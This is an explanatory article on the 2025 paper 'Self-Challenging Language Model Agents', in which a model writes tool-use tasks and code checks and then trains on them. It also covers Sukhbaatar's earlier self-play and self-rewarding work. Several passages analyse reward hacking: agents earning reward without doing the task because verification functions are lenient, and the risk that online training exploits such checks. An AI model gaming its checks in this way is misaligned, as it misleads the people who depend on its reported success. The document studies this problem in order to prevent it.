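# Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and Self-Challenging Language Model Agents

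## What problem does the paper address, and how does it continue Sukhbaatar's earlier work?

*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, by Zhou, Levine and colleagues, describes how a language model can learn to use software tools without human-written practice tasks. In this method, called the Self-Challenging Agent (SCA), the model tries out the tools, makes up tasks, writes a short program to check each one, and then trains on the results. The paper came out in June 2025 and appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

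Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, one of the five authors, was then a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. He was still listed there in March 2026 on *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), by Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues. According to Meta AI, he studied at the University of Tokyo, took his doctorate at New York University and works mainly on reasoning and memory in deep learning. The bibliography *Sainbayar Sukhbaatar* lists his 2018 thesis as *Elements of Intelligence: Memory, Communication and Intrinsic Motivation*. His work on intrinsic motivation, or learning without outside reward, leads to the 2025 paper.

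Yifei Zhou, the first author, came from UC Berkeley and did the work at FAIR. Sergey Levine is also at Berkeley, while Jason Weston and Xian Li were Sukhbaatar's colleagues at Meta. Li and Sukhbaatar are credited as equal advisors.

### Tools, rewards and the shortage of tasks

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Here, an agent is a language model that acts over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. For example, an agent might work at the support desk of an online shop, where a customer wants to return an order. The agent starts with the documentation of about fifteen functions. It asks the customer which order to return, writes a line of Python to look it up, reads the record, and writes another line to file the return. This adds a return to the shop's database, so the agent has changed something outside the conversation.

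In Zhou and colleagues' notation, the agent takes an action $a_t$ at step $t$, which may be a piece of code or a question to the customer. It then receives an observation $o_{t+1}$ and picks its next action based on everything it has seen and done so far. The action may also change the state of the environment, $s_t$, which here is the contents of the database. When the agent finishes after $T$ steps, a check $R_c(s_T, a_T)$ for the task $c$ takes the final state and the agent's final answer and returns a reward, which in this paper is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

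Reinforcement learning uses that number to train the agent. The agent attempts a task many times, the check scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in rewarded attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the agent how to process a return, but the agent learns only from the check's scores. If the check merely searched the agent's closing message for the word "returned", training would favour an agent that types the word without updating the database. A task that no agent could complete, such as returning an order that doesn't exist, also harms training, because every attempt scores zero, however sensible it was.

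Training also requires a large pool of varied tasks, each with its own reliable check. Practising on one return doesn't prepare a support agent for exchanges, cancellations, confused customers and orders it has never seen. Having people write the tasks and checks is slow and expensive. Earlier researchers had automated this work for particular settings, such as web navigation and fixing reported bugs in GitHub projects, but Zhou and colleagues wanted a procedure for any set of tools. They based it on what a human task-writer would do, which is to try out the tools and learn what is possible before writing a task.

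They tested the method in four environments from two existing benchmarks, M³ToolEval and TauBench:

- Calculation (M³ToolEval) gives the agent small toolkits for travel planning, DNA sequencing, message decoding and trade arithmetic, and compares its final answer with a reference solution.
- Web Browsing (M³ToolEval) has the agent find its answer by moving through web pages, with the same kind of comparison at the end.
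- Retail (TauBench) is the support desk of the running example, with a database of orders and a customer whom another language model plays.
- Airline (TauBench) has the same design, with flight bookings in place of shop orders.

In Calculation the agent can see everything relevant from the start, but in the other three environments most of it is hidden. For example, orders are stored in a database and can be seen only by querying it, so a task-writer that has read only the documentation can ask for a return but cannot know which orders there are to return. The authors also used the benchmarks' own tasks and checks only for the final test, not for training.

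### Alice and Bob

Sukhbaatar began working on agents that set their own tasks during his doctorate, and this early work did not involve language. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) set two versions of the same agent, named Alice and Bob, against each other in simple simulated worlds. On their poster, they summarized the idea as "Let the agent generate its own task and rewards!"

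Alice goes first, moving about and changing things, and then issues a stop action that hands control to Bob. If the world allows a reset, it returns to its starting state and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. If actions in the world can be undone, there is no reset and Bob has to put everything back as Alice found it. One of the test worlds was a maze with a light switch, a locked door and a switch to open it. Alice might turn on the light and open the door, and Bob would then have to do the same.

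The rewards depend only on how long each of them takes. With $t_A$ for Alice's steps, $t_B$ for Bob's, and $\gamma$ for a scaling constant, they are

$$R_B = -\gamma\, t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A).$$

Bob's reward is higher the faster he finishes. Alice's reward rises with the number of steps Bob takes and falls with the number she takes herself. If Bob fails, $t_B$ is set to the number of steps left in the episode when Alice stopped. In the maze, an episode lasted at most 80 steps and $\gamma$ was 0.1. If Alice stops after 10 steps and Bob fails, she gets 0.1 × (70 − 10) = 6. If she stops after 30 steps and he fails, she gets only 0.1 × (50 − 30) = 2. If Bob takes no more steps than she did, she gets nothing. Her best policy is therefore to look for the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do, one that is "only just beyond his current capabilities". Once he masters it, it no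 longer earns her a reward and she has to find another.

That is roughly what happened in one training run in the maze. Alice began by touching no objects, then moved on to tasks with one object, and later to tasks with two and three. An Alice that acted at random never got past one object. The most demanding test was a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft, in which the agent had to mine minerals, build a barracks and train soldiers in it. The agent learned much faster there with self-play than by practicing the target task alone, and its final score was also higher than that of a rival method that gave the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

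Some of this advantage comes from how Sukhbaatar and colleagues counted episodes. They included only those spent on the target task and left out the self-play episodes, because those used no outside reward. That is reasonable if outside reward is scarce, but it doesn't show that the agent needed less experience overall. The benefit also depended on how closely the invented tasks resembled the real one. The target task in the maze required the agent to turn on a light. When the researchers varied how often the light was off at the start of self-play, the gain shrank in the settings that taught Bob to leave the switch alone.

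Zhou and colleagues name asymmetric self-play as the forerunner of their method. In both, practice on invented tasks should help with real ones to the extent that the two require the same skills. In asymmetric self-play, Alice sets Bob a task by doing it herself, and if the environment resets, her success is good evidence that Bob can do it too. A shop customer instead makes requests in words, which can ask for something impossible or leave out which order is meant. An agent that writes its tasks in language therefore loses the assurance that they can be done.

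The 2025 paper also drops Alice's reward. As the Challenger, the model explores the tools and writes tasks, and as the Executor, it attempts those tasks and learns from them. The Challenger is fixed and gets no reward for finding tasks at the limit of the Executor's ability. The 2017 design had a built-in incentive to make tasks harder as Bob improved, but SCA as published has no equivalent.

### A model as its own judge

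The other predecessor, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, January 2024), concerns rewards. It opens with the thesis that "to achieve superhuman agents, future models require superhuman feedback", an idea that has recurred in this line of research since. Weston, Li and Sukhbaatar were co-authors.

The usual way to make a language model helpful was to collect human preferences between pairs of answers, train a separate reward model to predict them, and then train the language model against that reward model. The argument was that human judgement may limit how good the reward model can get, and that the language model may outgrow it, since the reward model stays frozen while the language model improves. The proposed remedy was to have one model both answer and judge, in the hope that its judging would improve along with its answers.

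Each round of the loop works like this:

1. A model writes new prompts in the style of a small set of human-written ones. In the main experiments this was a separate fixed model, though the authors report that the model in training can do it too.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores its answers out of five, against a written list of criteria such as relevance and completeness. It does so three times, and the average counts.
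4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. Training on these pairs, by a method called direct preference optimization, makes answers like the winner more likely relative to answers like the loser. The next round starts from the resulting model.

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, an open model that Meta had released in 2023. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer, and counted that as the first iteration. The loop then supplied 3,964 preference pairs for the second iteration and 6,942 for the third. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the results were:

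| Iteration | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.94% |
| 2 | 15.38% |
| 3 | 20.44% |

Each model also beat its predecessor in direct comparisons. The second won 55.5% against the first and lost 11.7%, and the third won 47.7% against the second and lost 12.5%. The model's scores came to agree better with human rankings too, which mattered more for the thesis because a frozen reward model cannot improve.

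All the models involved are long out of date, so the numbers are now mostly of historical interest. They were also never evidence for the thesis about superhuman feedback, because the model still lost about four in five comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, far from the superhuman level the opening sentence describes, and a language model did most of the grading. The experiment did show that a model could improve for two rounds by training on its own verdicts, with a little human seed data. The authors expected the effect to level off in practice. They also saw no improvement on mathematics and logical reasoning, and concluded that the training mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew. That fits the design, since a model that cannot tell a correct derivation from a plausible one will reward both.

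Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), with Sukhbaatar as last author, addressed this levelling-off in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued that earlier loops focused on improving answers and neglected judging, so the models quickly stopped improving. They added a step in which the model judges its own judgements and trains on that feedback as well. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model than the one in the 2024 paper, rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard, another test of how well a model responds to requests. The extra step needed no human labels, but it also added no outside information, because the same model judges the judgements.

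The group has kept working on judges since then. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), which Sukhbaatar co-wrote, uses a strong judge model during pretraining, when a model learns from raw text. Aggarwal and colleagues first train a judge on problems with checkable answers, then use its comparisons to reward another model, which is one way to base those comparisons on something outside the judge.

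### A reward that runs

A program can check a tool-using agent's work directly, because the agent's actions leave traces that the program can inspect. By contrast, Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), the earlier self-training method that Zhou and colleagues use as their baseline, relies on a language model's judgment. In PAE, a language model proposes tasks from the documentation and whatever is visible at the outset. After the agent attempts a task, a model reads the instruction and the record of the attempt and judges whether the agent succeeded. In the self-improvement experiments, the proposer, the agent and the judge are all the same Llama-3.1-8B.

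In the shop example, the agent might tell the customer that the return has gone through when it called the wrong function and filed an exchange. A judge that reads the transcript has to catch the error, and a model weak enough to make that mistake may well be too weak to catch it. SCA replaces the judge with a verification function, a short program that can look up the order in the database and output 0 if no return is recorded, regardless of what the agent says it did.

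As in the 2024 paper, the model writes its own reward, but it now writes the reward as code before the attempt, and a computer runs the code afterwards. With this approach, Llama-3.1-8B's average success rate across the four test environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. The approach only works for goals that leave a checkable result, such as a returned order, so it doesn't cover whether the agent was patient with the customer.

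It also leaves the model to write the check. A model that can misread an order can also write a program that accepts every attempt or rejects every attempt, and running that program faithfully doesn't fix it. Zhou and colleagues therefore require each task to include a worked solution that the check must accept and three failed attempts that it must reject. They call this format Code-as-Task.

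## How does an agent write a task that code can check?

In the Retail environment, the Challenger starts with a prompt that contains descriptions of the shop's tools, one finished example task and the ID of a customer in the database. Like any other agent, it then calls tools until it has enough information to write a task. Zhou and colleagues instruct it to look up the customer and the customer's orders first, and not to make up order numbers, item numbers or any other details.

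"Self-Challenging Language Model Agents" includes one of these sessions, in which Llama-3.1-70B plays the Challenger for a customer called Noah Brown. Its first call returns his address, email, two payment methods and the number of his only order. The second opens that order, and the third looks up one of the shop's products. The model then writes a task in which Noah exchanges one item for another, and it can take the numbers it needs from the records it has just read. The main experiments used the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as Challenger, so this session is probably tidier than most.

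The Challenger writes the instruction in ordinary language and the rest of the Code-as-Task in code. The example solution consists of the tool calls that would carry out the request, and the three failure cases are nearly correct calls with a mistake, such as the wrong payment account.

An automatic checker then resets the database and tests whether all the code runs and whether the verification function accepts the solution and rejects the failure cases. If a test fails, the checker sends the error message back and the Challenger revises the task. (The prompt warns the Challenger that it cannot redo an answer, which isn't quite true.)

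The reset is necessary because the Challenger is also urged in the prompt to try out its solution before submitting it, which changes the database. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, according to *τ-bench* (2024), in which Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced the Retail and Airline environments. Without a reset, a correct solution could fail because the Challenger had already returned the item, and a failure case could pass because the record of the earlier, correct return would still be there.

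The model writes the training tasks itself, but the researchers put example tasks in its prompts. The Retail example features a customer who is "pessimistic, outgoing, sad" and wants to exchange a water bottle. The benchmark's own tasks are similar. One describes a customer who is sad and in debt and wants to return a water bottle. So the prompt shows the model what a task for this shop should look like.

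### Returning a skateboard

Zhou and colleagues give an example of a high-quality task. A customer named Olivia Nguyen wants to return the skateboard from order #W112 and have the refund sent to her PayPal account, `paypal_77`. The instruction contains her name, email address and request. The simulated customer receives this instruction, and the agent learns only what she tells it.

The verification function looks up order #W112 and tests two conditions. The first item on the order's return list must be number 6843647669, which is the skateboard, and the refund must go to `paypal_77`. To satisfy both, the agent needs one call to the shop's return tool, which takes an order number, a list of items and a payment account. A failure case might make the same call with a different item or a different account. Applied to some possible attempts, the two conditions give these rewards:

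| What the agent does | Item condition | Refund condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the skateboard, refund to PayPal | Met | Met | 1 |
| Returns a different item, refund to PayPal | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Returns the skateboard, refund to a credit card | Met | Not met | 0 |
| Returns the skateboard and a second item listed after it, refund to PayPal | Met | Met | 1 |

Olivia would notice the mistake in the last attempt, but the function misses it because it checks only the first item on the list and never counts the items. In another task that Zhou and colleagues print, about a thermostat, the function does count the returned items. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem in the original benchmark by comparing the whole database after an attempt with the correct final database, so any unrequested change means failure. The Challenger's function checks only the fields that the Challenger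 included. Failure cases help catch such gaps, but three cases test only three mistakes.

### A check that accepts the wrong item

The check is much looser in a second example, where a customer wants to exchange a green steel water bottle for a glass one. The verification function tests only whether the order's status is "pending (item modified)". The example solution modifies the order correctly, which changes the status, so the function returns success.

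It would also return success if the agent swapped the bottle for the wrong product or charged the wrong account, because any modification produces the same status. An agent trained on this task could get the reward without reading what the customer asked for. An attempt that gets a reward of 1 without fulfilling the instruction is called a false positive.

A failure case can expose the fault, but the example solution cannot, because a correct solution passes both loose and strict checks. Suppose the Challenger adds a failure case that makes the same call with the wrong new item. That call also changes the status to "pending (item modified)", so the function accepts it. The checker then rejects the task because a failure case passed.

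The water bottle in this task also has the same item numbers as the one in the prompt's example, so the Challenger had copied much of its request instead of inventing one. The task comes from a version of the method without failure cases. Zhou and colleagues found that some functions in that version were so loose that they returned success when the agent had done nothing. Human-written benchmarks can have the same fault. About 40% of the Airline test tasks counted as solved if the agent took no action, and the researchers removed those tasks from their experiments.

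### Why not let a model judge?

The PAE baseline, which uses a language-model judge, comes from *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) and was designed for agents that browse websites using screenshots. Yifei Zhou, its joint first author, and Levine, a co-author, also co-wrote *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*. PAE's proposer received only a website's name or a few screenshots from a person's visit. Its judge received the last three screenshots of an attempt and the agent's final answer.

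They had also tried checks written as code, which worked worse than the judge. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, three examples of verification functions and asked it to write more. It often invented the criterion for success, for example by requiring the agent to reach a web address that did not exist, which made most of the tasks impossible. When Claude 3 Sonnet acted as judge instead, its verdicts differed from human annotators' in only 8.6% of individual attempts.

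Six months later, code worked better, for good reasons. A proposer that knows only a website's name has to guess what a finished task looks like, but the Challenger has seen the records. Nobody tested the invented web addresses against a worked solution, which would have failed and exposed them. The 2024 paper also called code-based checks impractical without access to a website's hidden state, and TauBench provides both that access and a reset. SCA would be much harder to apply to a live shop.

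The judge had changed too, from Claude 3 Sonnet to Llama-3.1-8B. In the PAE paper, Zhou and colleagues had warned that open models hallucinated too much to be reliable judges. But in their own results, the agent reached 21.7% on a set of real-website tasks with the small open model Qwen2VL-7B as both proposer and judge, against 22.3% with Claude 3 Sonnet in both roles. So the 2025 comparison shows that SCA beats PAE when a small model has to do everything, but not that checking with code beats using a good judge.

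In Retail, PAE's tasks had problems even before anyone judged an attempt. In one task, the customer wants to find any pending orders, return "some items" from delivered orders, exchange the remaining items for others of the same type, and then cancel whatever is still pending. The proposer wrote this without looking at the account, so the orders might not exist. The task also doesn't specify which items to return, so two careful people could disagree about whether an agent had completed it.

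### Checking the tasks by hand

To find out what each part of the format contributes, Zhou and colleagues compared four ways of generating Retail tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. One was PAE, and the other three added the parts of a Code-as-Task in turn. Each addition made the filter stricter, and fewer of the generated tasks survived:

| Parts of the task | What the filter requires | Share of tasks that survive |
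|---|---|---|
| Instruction and verification function | The function runs | 47.7% |
| The same, plus a solution | The solution passes | 9.5% |
| The same, plus failure cases | The solution passes and every failure case fails | 5.2% |

More than half of the functions did not run. Only 5.2% of tasks survived, so a training set of 800, the size used in the main experiments, requires generating roughly 15,000. Generating the Retail tasks took 32 hours on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, and fine-tuning took another three. The method saves human effort but uses a lot of computing time on tasks that it discards.

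The researchers then had Llama-3.1-8B attempt 50 surviving tasks from each of the four variants. One author read all the attempts and sorted them into four groups. True positives and true negatives were attempts the reward scored correctly. False positives included attempts that returned an order when the task was to exchange it. False negatives were attempts that got no reward because the task was flawed, for example because it involved an order that did not exist.

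PAE's tasks produced many false negatives, mostly because they were ambiguous or impossible. Having the Challenger explore the shop and write a verification function helped only a little. One of the resulting functions looked up an order that did not exist, even though the Challenger, a small model, had been told to use real records and could have checked.

Adding a solution sharply reduced false negatives. If a task involves an order that doesn't exist, no tool call can return it, so the solution fails and the filter removes the task. But false positives rose, even though the filter was stricter. A task can pass because the Challenger wrote a correct solution to a strict check, or because it wrote a check that accepts almost anything. A weak model rarely writes a correct solution to a strict check, so tasks with loose checks make up a larger share of those that remain.

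For example, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 generated tasks have a loose check that accepts everything, and that the other 950 have sound checks, which the solution passes 5% of the time. Filtering keeps all 50 tasks with loose checks and about 48 of the others, so the share with loose checks rises from 5% to about half.

Failure cases remove these tasks, because a check that accepts everything also accepts the failure cases. With the full format, the annotator found no false positives. Avoiding false positives is particularly important for rejection fine-tuning, because the model learns to imitate its rewarded attempts, including any rewarded by mistake. False negatives do less harm, since they only waste attempts.

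But the study was small. With no false positives in 50 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, and the rate among rewarded attempts could be higher, since some of the 50 earned no reward. The only annotator could see the reward and the verification function while judging. The large differences between variants are probably real, but the evidence is too weak to support the claim that failure cases "completely remove" false positives.

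### What the filter misses

Many false negatives remained even with the full format, mostly because the instruction lacked information the agent needed. In the thermostat task, the customer asks to return a Smart Thermostat "from the order" and gives its item number and a PayPal account. The verification function is strict and the order exists, but the instruction includes no name, email address or user ID, so the agent cannot find the customer's account.

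The filter cannot detect this because it never uses the instruction. It only runs the solution against the verification function, and the Challenger already had the order number when it wrote both. The solution can therefore pass even if the customer never identifies the order. Asking the customer doesn't help, because the researchers tell the model that plays the customer to say it doesn't remember missing details rather than invent them.

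The researchers may add to the problem by removing the order number from the instruction after the Challenger writes a Retail task. They do this so that the agent has to log in to the customer's account and find the order itself, which is realistic if the remaining text still identifies the order. If it doesn't, a clear request becomes something like "Help me return one of my latest orders", the paper's example of an incomplete instruction. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many of the false negatives arose this way.

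Yao and colleagues had to solve the same problem when they built TauBench. They drafted each instruction, had a GPT-4 agent attempt the task, read the record and reworded whatever had been unclear, repeating this until they were sure that only one outcome was possible. They also ran each Retail task more than 40 times and rechecked those that the agent rarely or never solved. A low success rate can mean that a task is hard or broken, and a person had to read the attempts to tell which. SCA has no such step, and Zhou and colleagues leave the problem open.

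A filter that discards 95% of the tasks could leave a rather uniform set. To check this, the researchers compared the lengths of the example solutions before and after filtering, using length as a measure of difficulty. The distribution kept its shape when Llama-3.1-70B was the Challenger but became narrower with Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers conclude that the filter only removes the poor tasks that weaker models tend to write.

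That may be right, but long solutions also give a weak model more chances to make a mistake. If the model gets each tool call right half the time, a one-call solution passes 50% of the time and a three-call solution 12.5%, even if both tasks are equally worthwhile. The narrowing also affects the main results, since the 8B model wrote the training tasks for them. Length is also a poor measure of variety, because a thousand tasks that each return one item would all have solutions of about the same length.

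The full format doesn't apply equally in all four environments. The Airline prompt has the same parts as the Retail one. In Calculation, the printed prompt calls for an instruction, an expected answer and a solution that produces that answer. The verification function compares the agent's answer with the expected one. Failure cases add little there because they are just wrong answers, which the comparison already rejects.

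Under the printed prompt for Web Browsing, the Challenger has to write only an instruction and an expected answer. It first explores the web pages for ten rounds, then writes a question in the style of two examples, one about an employee's department and the other about the price of a "Legendary Wand". There is no solution to run, so the expected answer is only as reliable as the Challenger's reading of the pages. The 8B agent's largest gain from training on its own tasks was later in Web Browsing, and solutions and failure cases are unlikely to explain that gain because the prompt didn't require them.

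## How much did agents improve by training on their own tasks?

Once enough tasks have passed the filter, the Executor attempts each one several times, and the verification functions score the attempts. In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues then trained the model with a one-step version of REINFORCE, which they describe as the most basic method of reinforcement learning. In simplified notation, the method minimizes the loss

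$$L = -\sum_{c} \mathbb{E}\Big[ R_c \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) \Big].$$

The first sum runs over the tasks $c$ that the Challenger wrote, and $R_c$ is the reward from that task's verification function. $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the Executor gives to action $a_t$ after $h_t$, which is everything it has seen and done so far. The sum of the logarithms measures how likely the Executor is to produce the actions of a whole attempt, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over its attempts at the task.

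Because the reward is always 0 or 1, a failed attempt's sum is multiplied by zero and drops out of the formula, while a successful attempt's sum is unchanged. Lowering the loss then means making each action in the successful attempts more likely, which is also how models learn to imitate written examples. So the researchers can collect attempts, discard the failures and fine-tune the model on the rest. This is called rejection fine-tuning.

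The model therefore learns nothing from its failures, and the tasks it already solves most often supply the most examples. With 15 attempts per task, a task it solves 12 times supplies 12 examples, and a task it solves once supplies one. In the 2017 self-play experiments, by contrast, Alice got the most reward for tasks that Bob couldn't yet do.

### Results on the test tasks

For each environment, the researchers generated 800 tasks and 12,000 attempts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained a separate copy of that model on them. They tested each copy on the benchmarks' human-made tasks, with four attempts at each task. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and Pass@4 is the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts.

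The table gives Pass@1 in percent. The distilled models learned from attempts by the larger Llama-3.1-70B, and GPT-4o was an OpenAI model of 2024.

| Model | Calculation | Web Browsing | Retail | Airline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 20.3 | 16.2 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 12.0 |
| Self-trained with PAE | 27.6 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| Self-trained with SCA | 31.8 | 44.9 | 13.0 | 4.2 | 23.5 |
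| Distilled with PAE tasks | 44.3 | 45.6 | 23.7 | 6.7 | 30.1 |
| Distilled with SCA tasks | 43.2 | 50.0 | 28.9 | 6.7 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 57.3 | 64.0 | 34.6 | 9.2 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 72.4 | 52.9 | 18.7 | 15.8 | 40.0 |

SCA improved the 8B model in all four environments without help from a stronger model. PAE, which uses a language model as a judge, produced a clear improvement only in Calculation.

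The gains were uneven. SCA added 11.5 points in Calculation, 28.7 in Web Browsing, 4.1 in Retail and 1.7 in Airline. Web Browsing accounted for 62% of the total gain. Across the other three, the average rose from 10.6% to 16.3%, an increase of about half.

The average success rate rose from 12.0% to 23.5%, a factor of 1.96. In the first version of the abstract, Zhou and colleagues called this "over a two-fold improvement", which is a slight overstatement. In the version published at NeurIPS, they changed it to "a two-fold average success rate increase", which is accurate when rounded.

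Web Browsing may have improved so much because the Challenger spent ten rounds looking through the pages before it wrote a question, whereas PAE's proposer saw only the landing page. PAE's web tasks were still useful, since distillation with them reached 45.6%, close to the 50.0% with SCA's. Distillation uses no rewards, so unreliable verdicts from the 8B judge probably caused much of the damage in self-training. The 70B model may also have been able to handle vague tasks sensibly when the 8B model could not. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

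The Airline results come from too few tasks to show much. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of Princeton University's agent leaderboard, lists 50 tasks in the original test. Zhou and colleagues removed the 40% that an agent could pass by doing nothing, which leaves about 30 tasks and 120 attempts. The rise from 2.5% to 4.2% therefore means five successes instead of three. PAE's fall to zero, which the paper presents as a drop of ten points in Pass@4, is a difference of three tasks.

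Web Browsing is also a small test, and its percentages are consistent with a set of 34 tasks. But successes rose from about 22 to 61 out of 136 attempts, which is hard to attribute to luck.

Without this training, Llama-3.1-8B can do badly at this kind of work. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, includes one of its failed attempts on the page *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026), which covers the successor to the TauBench environment. The customer wants to remove a passenger from a booking. The agent first tries to change a reservation under a number the customer never gave, for a "John Doe" who isn't in the database. It then finds the right booking, sends a change that the tool rejects, and repeats the identical call four more times. A model like this rarely succeeds by chance, so rejection fine-tuning has few good attempts to work with.

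Average Pass@4 rose from 27.9% to 41.3%, a smaller proportional increase than for Pass@1. Before training, the model solved 42.1% of the Web Browsing tasks at least once in four attempts, and afterwards it solved 44.9% in a single attempt. So part of the gain is greater reliability on tasks the model could already solve sometimes. It is harder to tell whether the model also learned to solve tasks it could not solve before, because four attempts can easily miss a task that it solves one time in fifty.

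### Learning from a larger model

SCA's tasks can also help a model learn from a stronger one. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote the tasks, but Llama-3.1-70B attempted them, and the 8B model learned to imitate those attempts. This raised the 8B model's average to 32.2%, a gain of 20.2 points, compared with 11.5 points from self-training.

The choice of tasks made less difference here, because vague tasks do less harm when a competent model demonstrates how to handle them. SCA beat PAE by only 2.1 points on average, and PAE was slightly ahead in Calculation, where the tool documentation contains nearly everything a task-writer needs. SCA's clearest lead was in Retail, where it scored 28.9% to PAE's 23.7%.

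The researchers kept the 70B model's failed attempts as well as its successful ones. Training on the successes alone lowered the average to 27.8%, with most of the loss in Calculation (from 43.2% to 33.3%) and Web Browsing (from 50.0% to 41.2%). They attribute this to useful steps in a strong model's failures, such as noticing a mistake and reasoning about it. The larger training set may also have helped, and the experiment didn't control for its size.

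### Training with fresh attempts

Rejection fine-tuning is an offline method, in which the model makes all its attempts before training starts. In online reinforcement learning, the model makes new attempts after each update, so its training data reflects its current abilities. The researchers compared the two approaches in Calculation, using the same tasks.

Training on its own tasks with the offline methods, rejection fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, raised the 8B model's Pass@1 from 20.3% to as much as 31.8%. With the online methods, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), it reached 43.2%. Distillation from a model almost nine times its size gave the same result in the same environment.

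Online training was also less stable. Without careful tuning, GRPO's success rate suddenly dropped to 0% near the end of training. Calculation is the easiest environment for online training because its check only compares an answer with the expected one. In Retail, a model that keeps practising against the same verification functions would have more chances to find and exploit one that is too lenient. Zhou and colleagues report no online results for the other three environments.

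Online training also repeats the slowest step, the Executor's attempts at the tasks. The self-training experiments took 192 hours on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. The attempts took 96 of those hours, writing the tasks took 80, and fine-tuning took 12.

### More tasks or more attempts?

With a fixed budget, a researcher can generate more tasks or have the model attempt the same tasks more often. Zhou and colleagues compared these options in Calculation by using sets of 200, 400 and 800 tasks and increasing the number of attempts for each set.

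More attempts always improved the model's results on the tasks it trained on. On the test tasks, the outcome depended on the size of the set:

- With 200 tasks, more attempts made the results slightly worse.
- With 400 tasks, they helped only marginally.
- With 800 tasks, they brought steady improvement.

This is probably because a model that practises a few tasks repeatedly learns the answers to those tasks and little else. The strict filter is therefore a bigger problem than it seems, because the method needs many different tasks and the filter discards most of them.

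The tasks themselves could also have been better. For comparison, the researchers built another 800 Calculation tasks with more human help. They wrote five example tasks for each of the four toolkits, modelled on the test tasks, and had Llama-3.1-8B produce similar ones from detailed documentation. The model tried to solve each task 16 times. The researchers kept a task if between 25% and 50% of the attempts agreed on an answer, and took that answer as correct. They also inspected the tasks by hand throughout the process.

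Training on these tasks with PPO gave better test results than training on SCA's tasks with the same settings. Zhou and colleagues call the curated tasks "oracle" tasks and attribute the gap to the quality of SCA's tasks. But the curated tasks also resembled the test tasks by design, and the agreement rule removed those that were very easy or hopelessly hard for the model. SCA has no such control over difficulty, and adding it might close some of the gap.

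### Did the agent learn anything general?

The results above come from four separate models, one per environment. When the researchers trained a single model on all the data, it averaged 23.0%, compared with 23.5% for the separate models. If the agent had been learning general skills, such as planning or recovering from errors, practice in one environment should have helped in the others.

The researchers read attempts from before and after training and found that the model had mostly learned the peculiarities of each environment. In Calculation, for example, the hotel-booking tool accepts arguments only by name, and an untrained agent gets this wrong. In Retail, the agent has to ask for the customer's email address and ZIP code before it looks at the account.

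That is still useful to a shop that wants an agent for its own tools, and one model can apparently learn all four environments with little loss. A more direct test of general skill would be to train the model in three environments and test it in the fourth, but the paper doesn't include one.

### How these scores compare with today's

These experiments used models from 2024, and the results are from 2025. Agents have become far better since. In OpenRouter's tests on the Airline tasks in TauBench's successor, GPT-5.1 had the top score, 80.0%, on 20 November 2026. *τ-knowledge* (2026), from TauBench's developer Sierra, reports that leading models routinely score above 80% in Airline and Retail.

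Small models have improved too. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, the open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 49.3% in Airline and 35.7% in Retail, although it is only slightly larger than Llama-3.1-8B.

These figures cannot be compared directly with SCA's 4.2% in Airline or 13.0% in Retail, because the test conditions differ. OpenRouter keeps the tasks that an agent can pass by changing nothing, and allows 200 steps where Zhou and colleagues allowed 15. The simulated customer also affects the scores, and OpenRouter uses Gemini 2.5 Flash for it, while Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o for the final tests and Llama-3.1-8B during training.

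The test setup can affect scores substantially. *J-tau* reports that the open model Kimi-K3 scored 49.1% on *J-tau*'s Retail tasks but 69.0% on those of another Japanese version of the benchmark, which gives the simulated customer different instructions. The comparisons within the 2025 paper are therefore more informative than its absolute scores, since all its models were tested under the same conditions.

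According to the Princeton page on the original Airline test, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous descriptions. Zhou and colleagues removed about 20 tasks, but even if all of those were faulty, about four of the remaining 30 would be too. Sierra has since corrected tasks in both Airline and Retail, as it announced in *τ³-Bench* (2026).

Current scores may also be partly due to models remembering the tasks and shop policies, which are public. When Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) created *τ^τ-Bench*, which tests whether AI systems can build customer-service agents, they replaced every policy value in Airline and Retail to keep models from recalling them.

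Sierra has moved on to a harder test, in which a bank's support agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The best model solved 25.5% of these tasks in March 2026. In Artificial Analysis's *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the same test, Qwen3.8 Max now leads with 51.3%.

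## What have later studies found, and how far can such self-training go?

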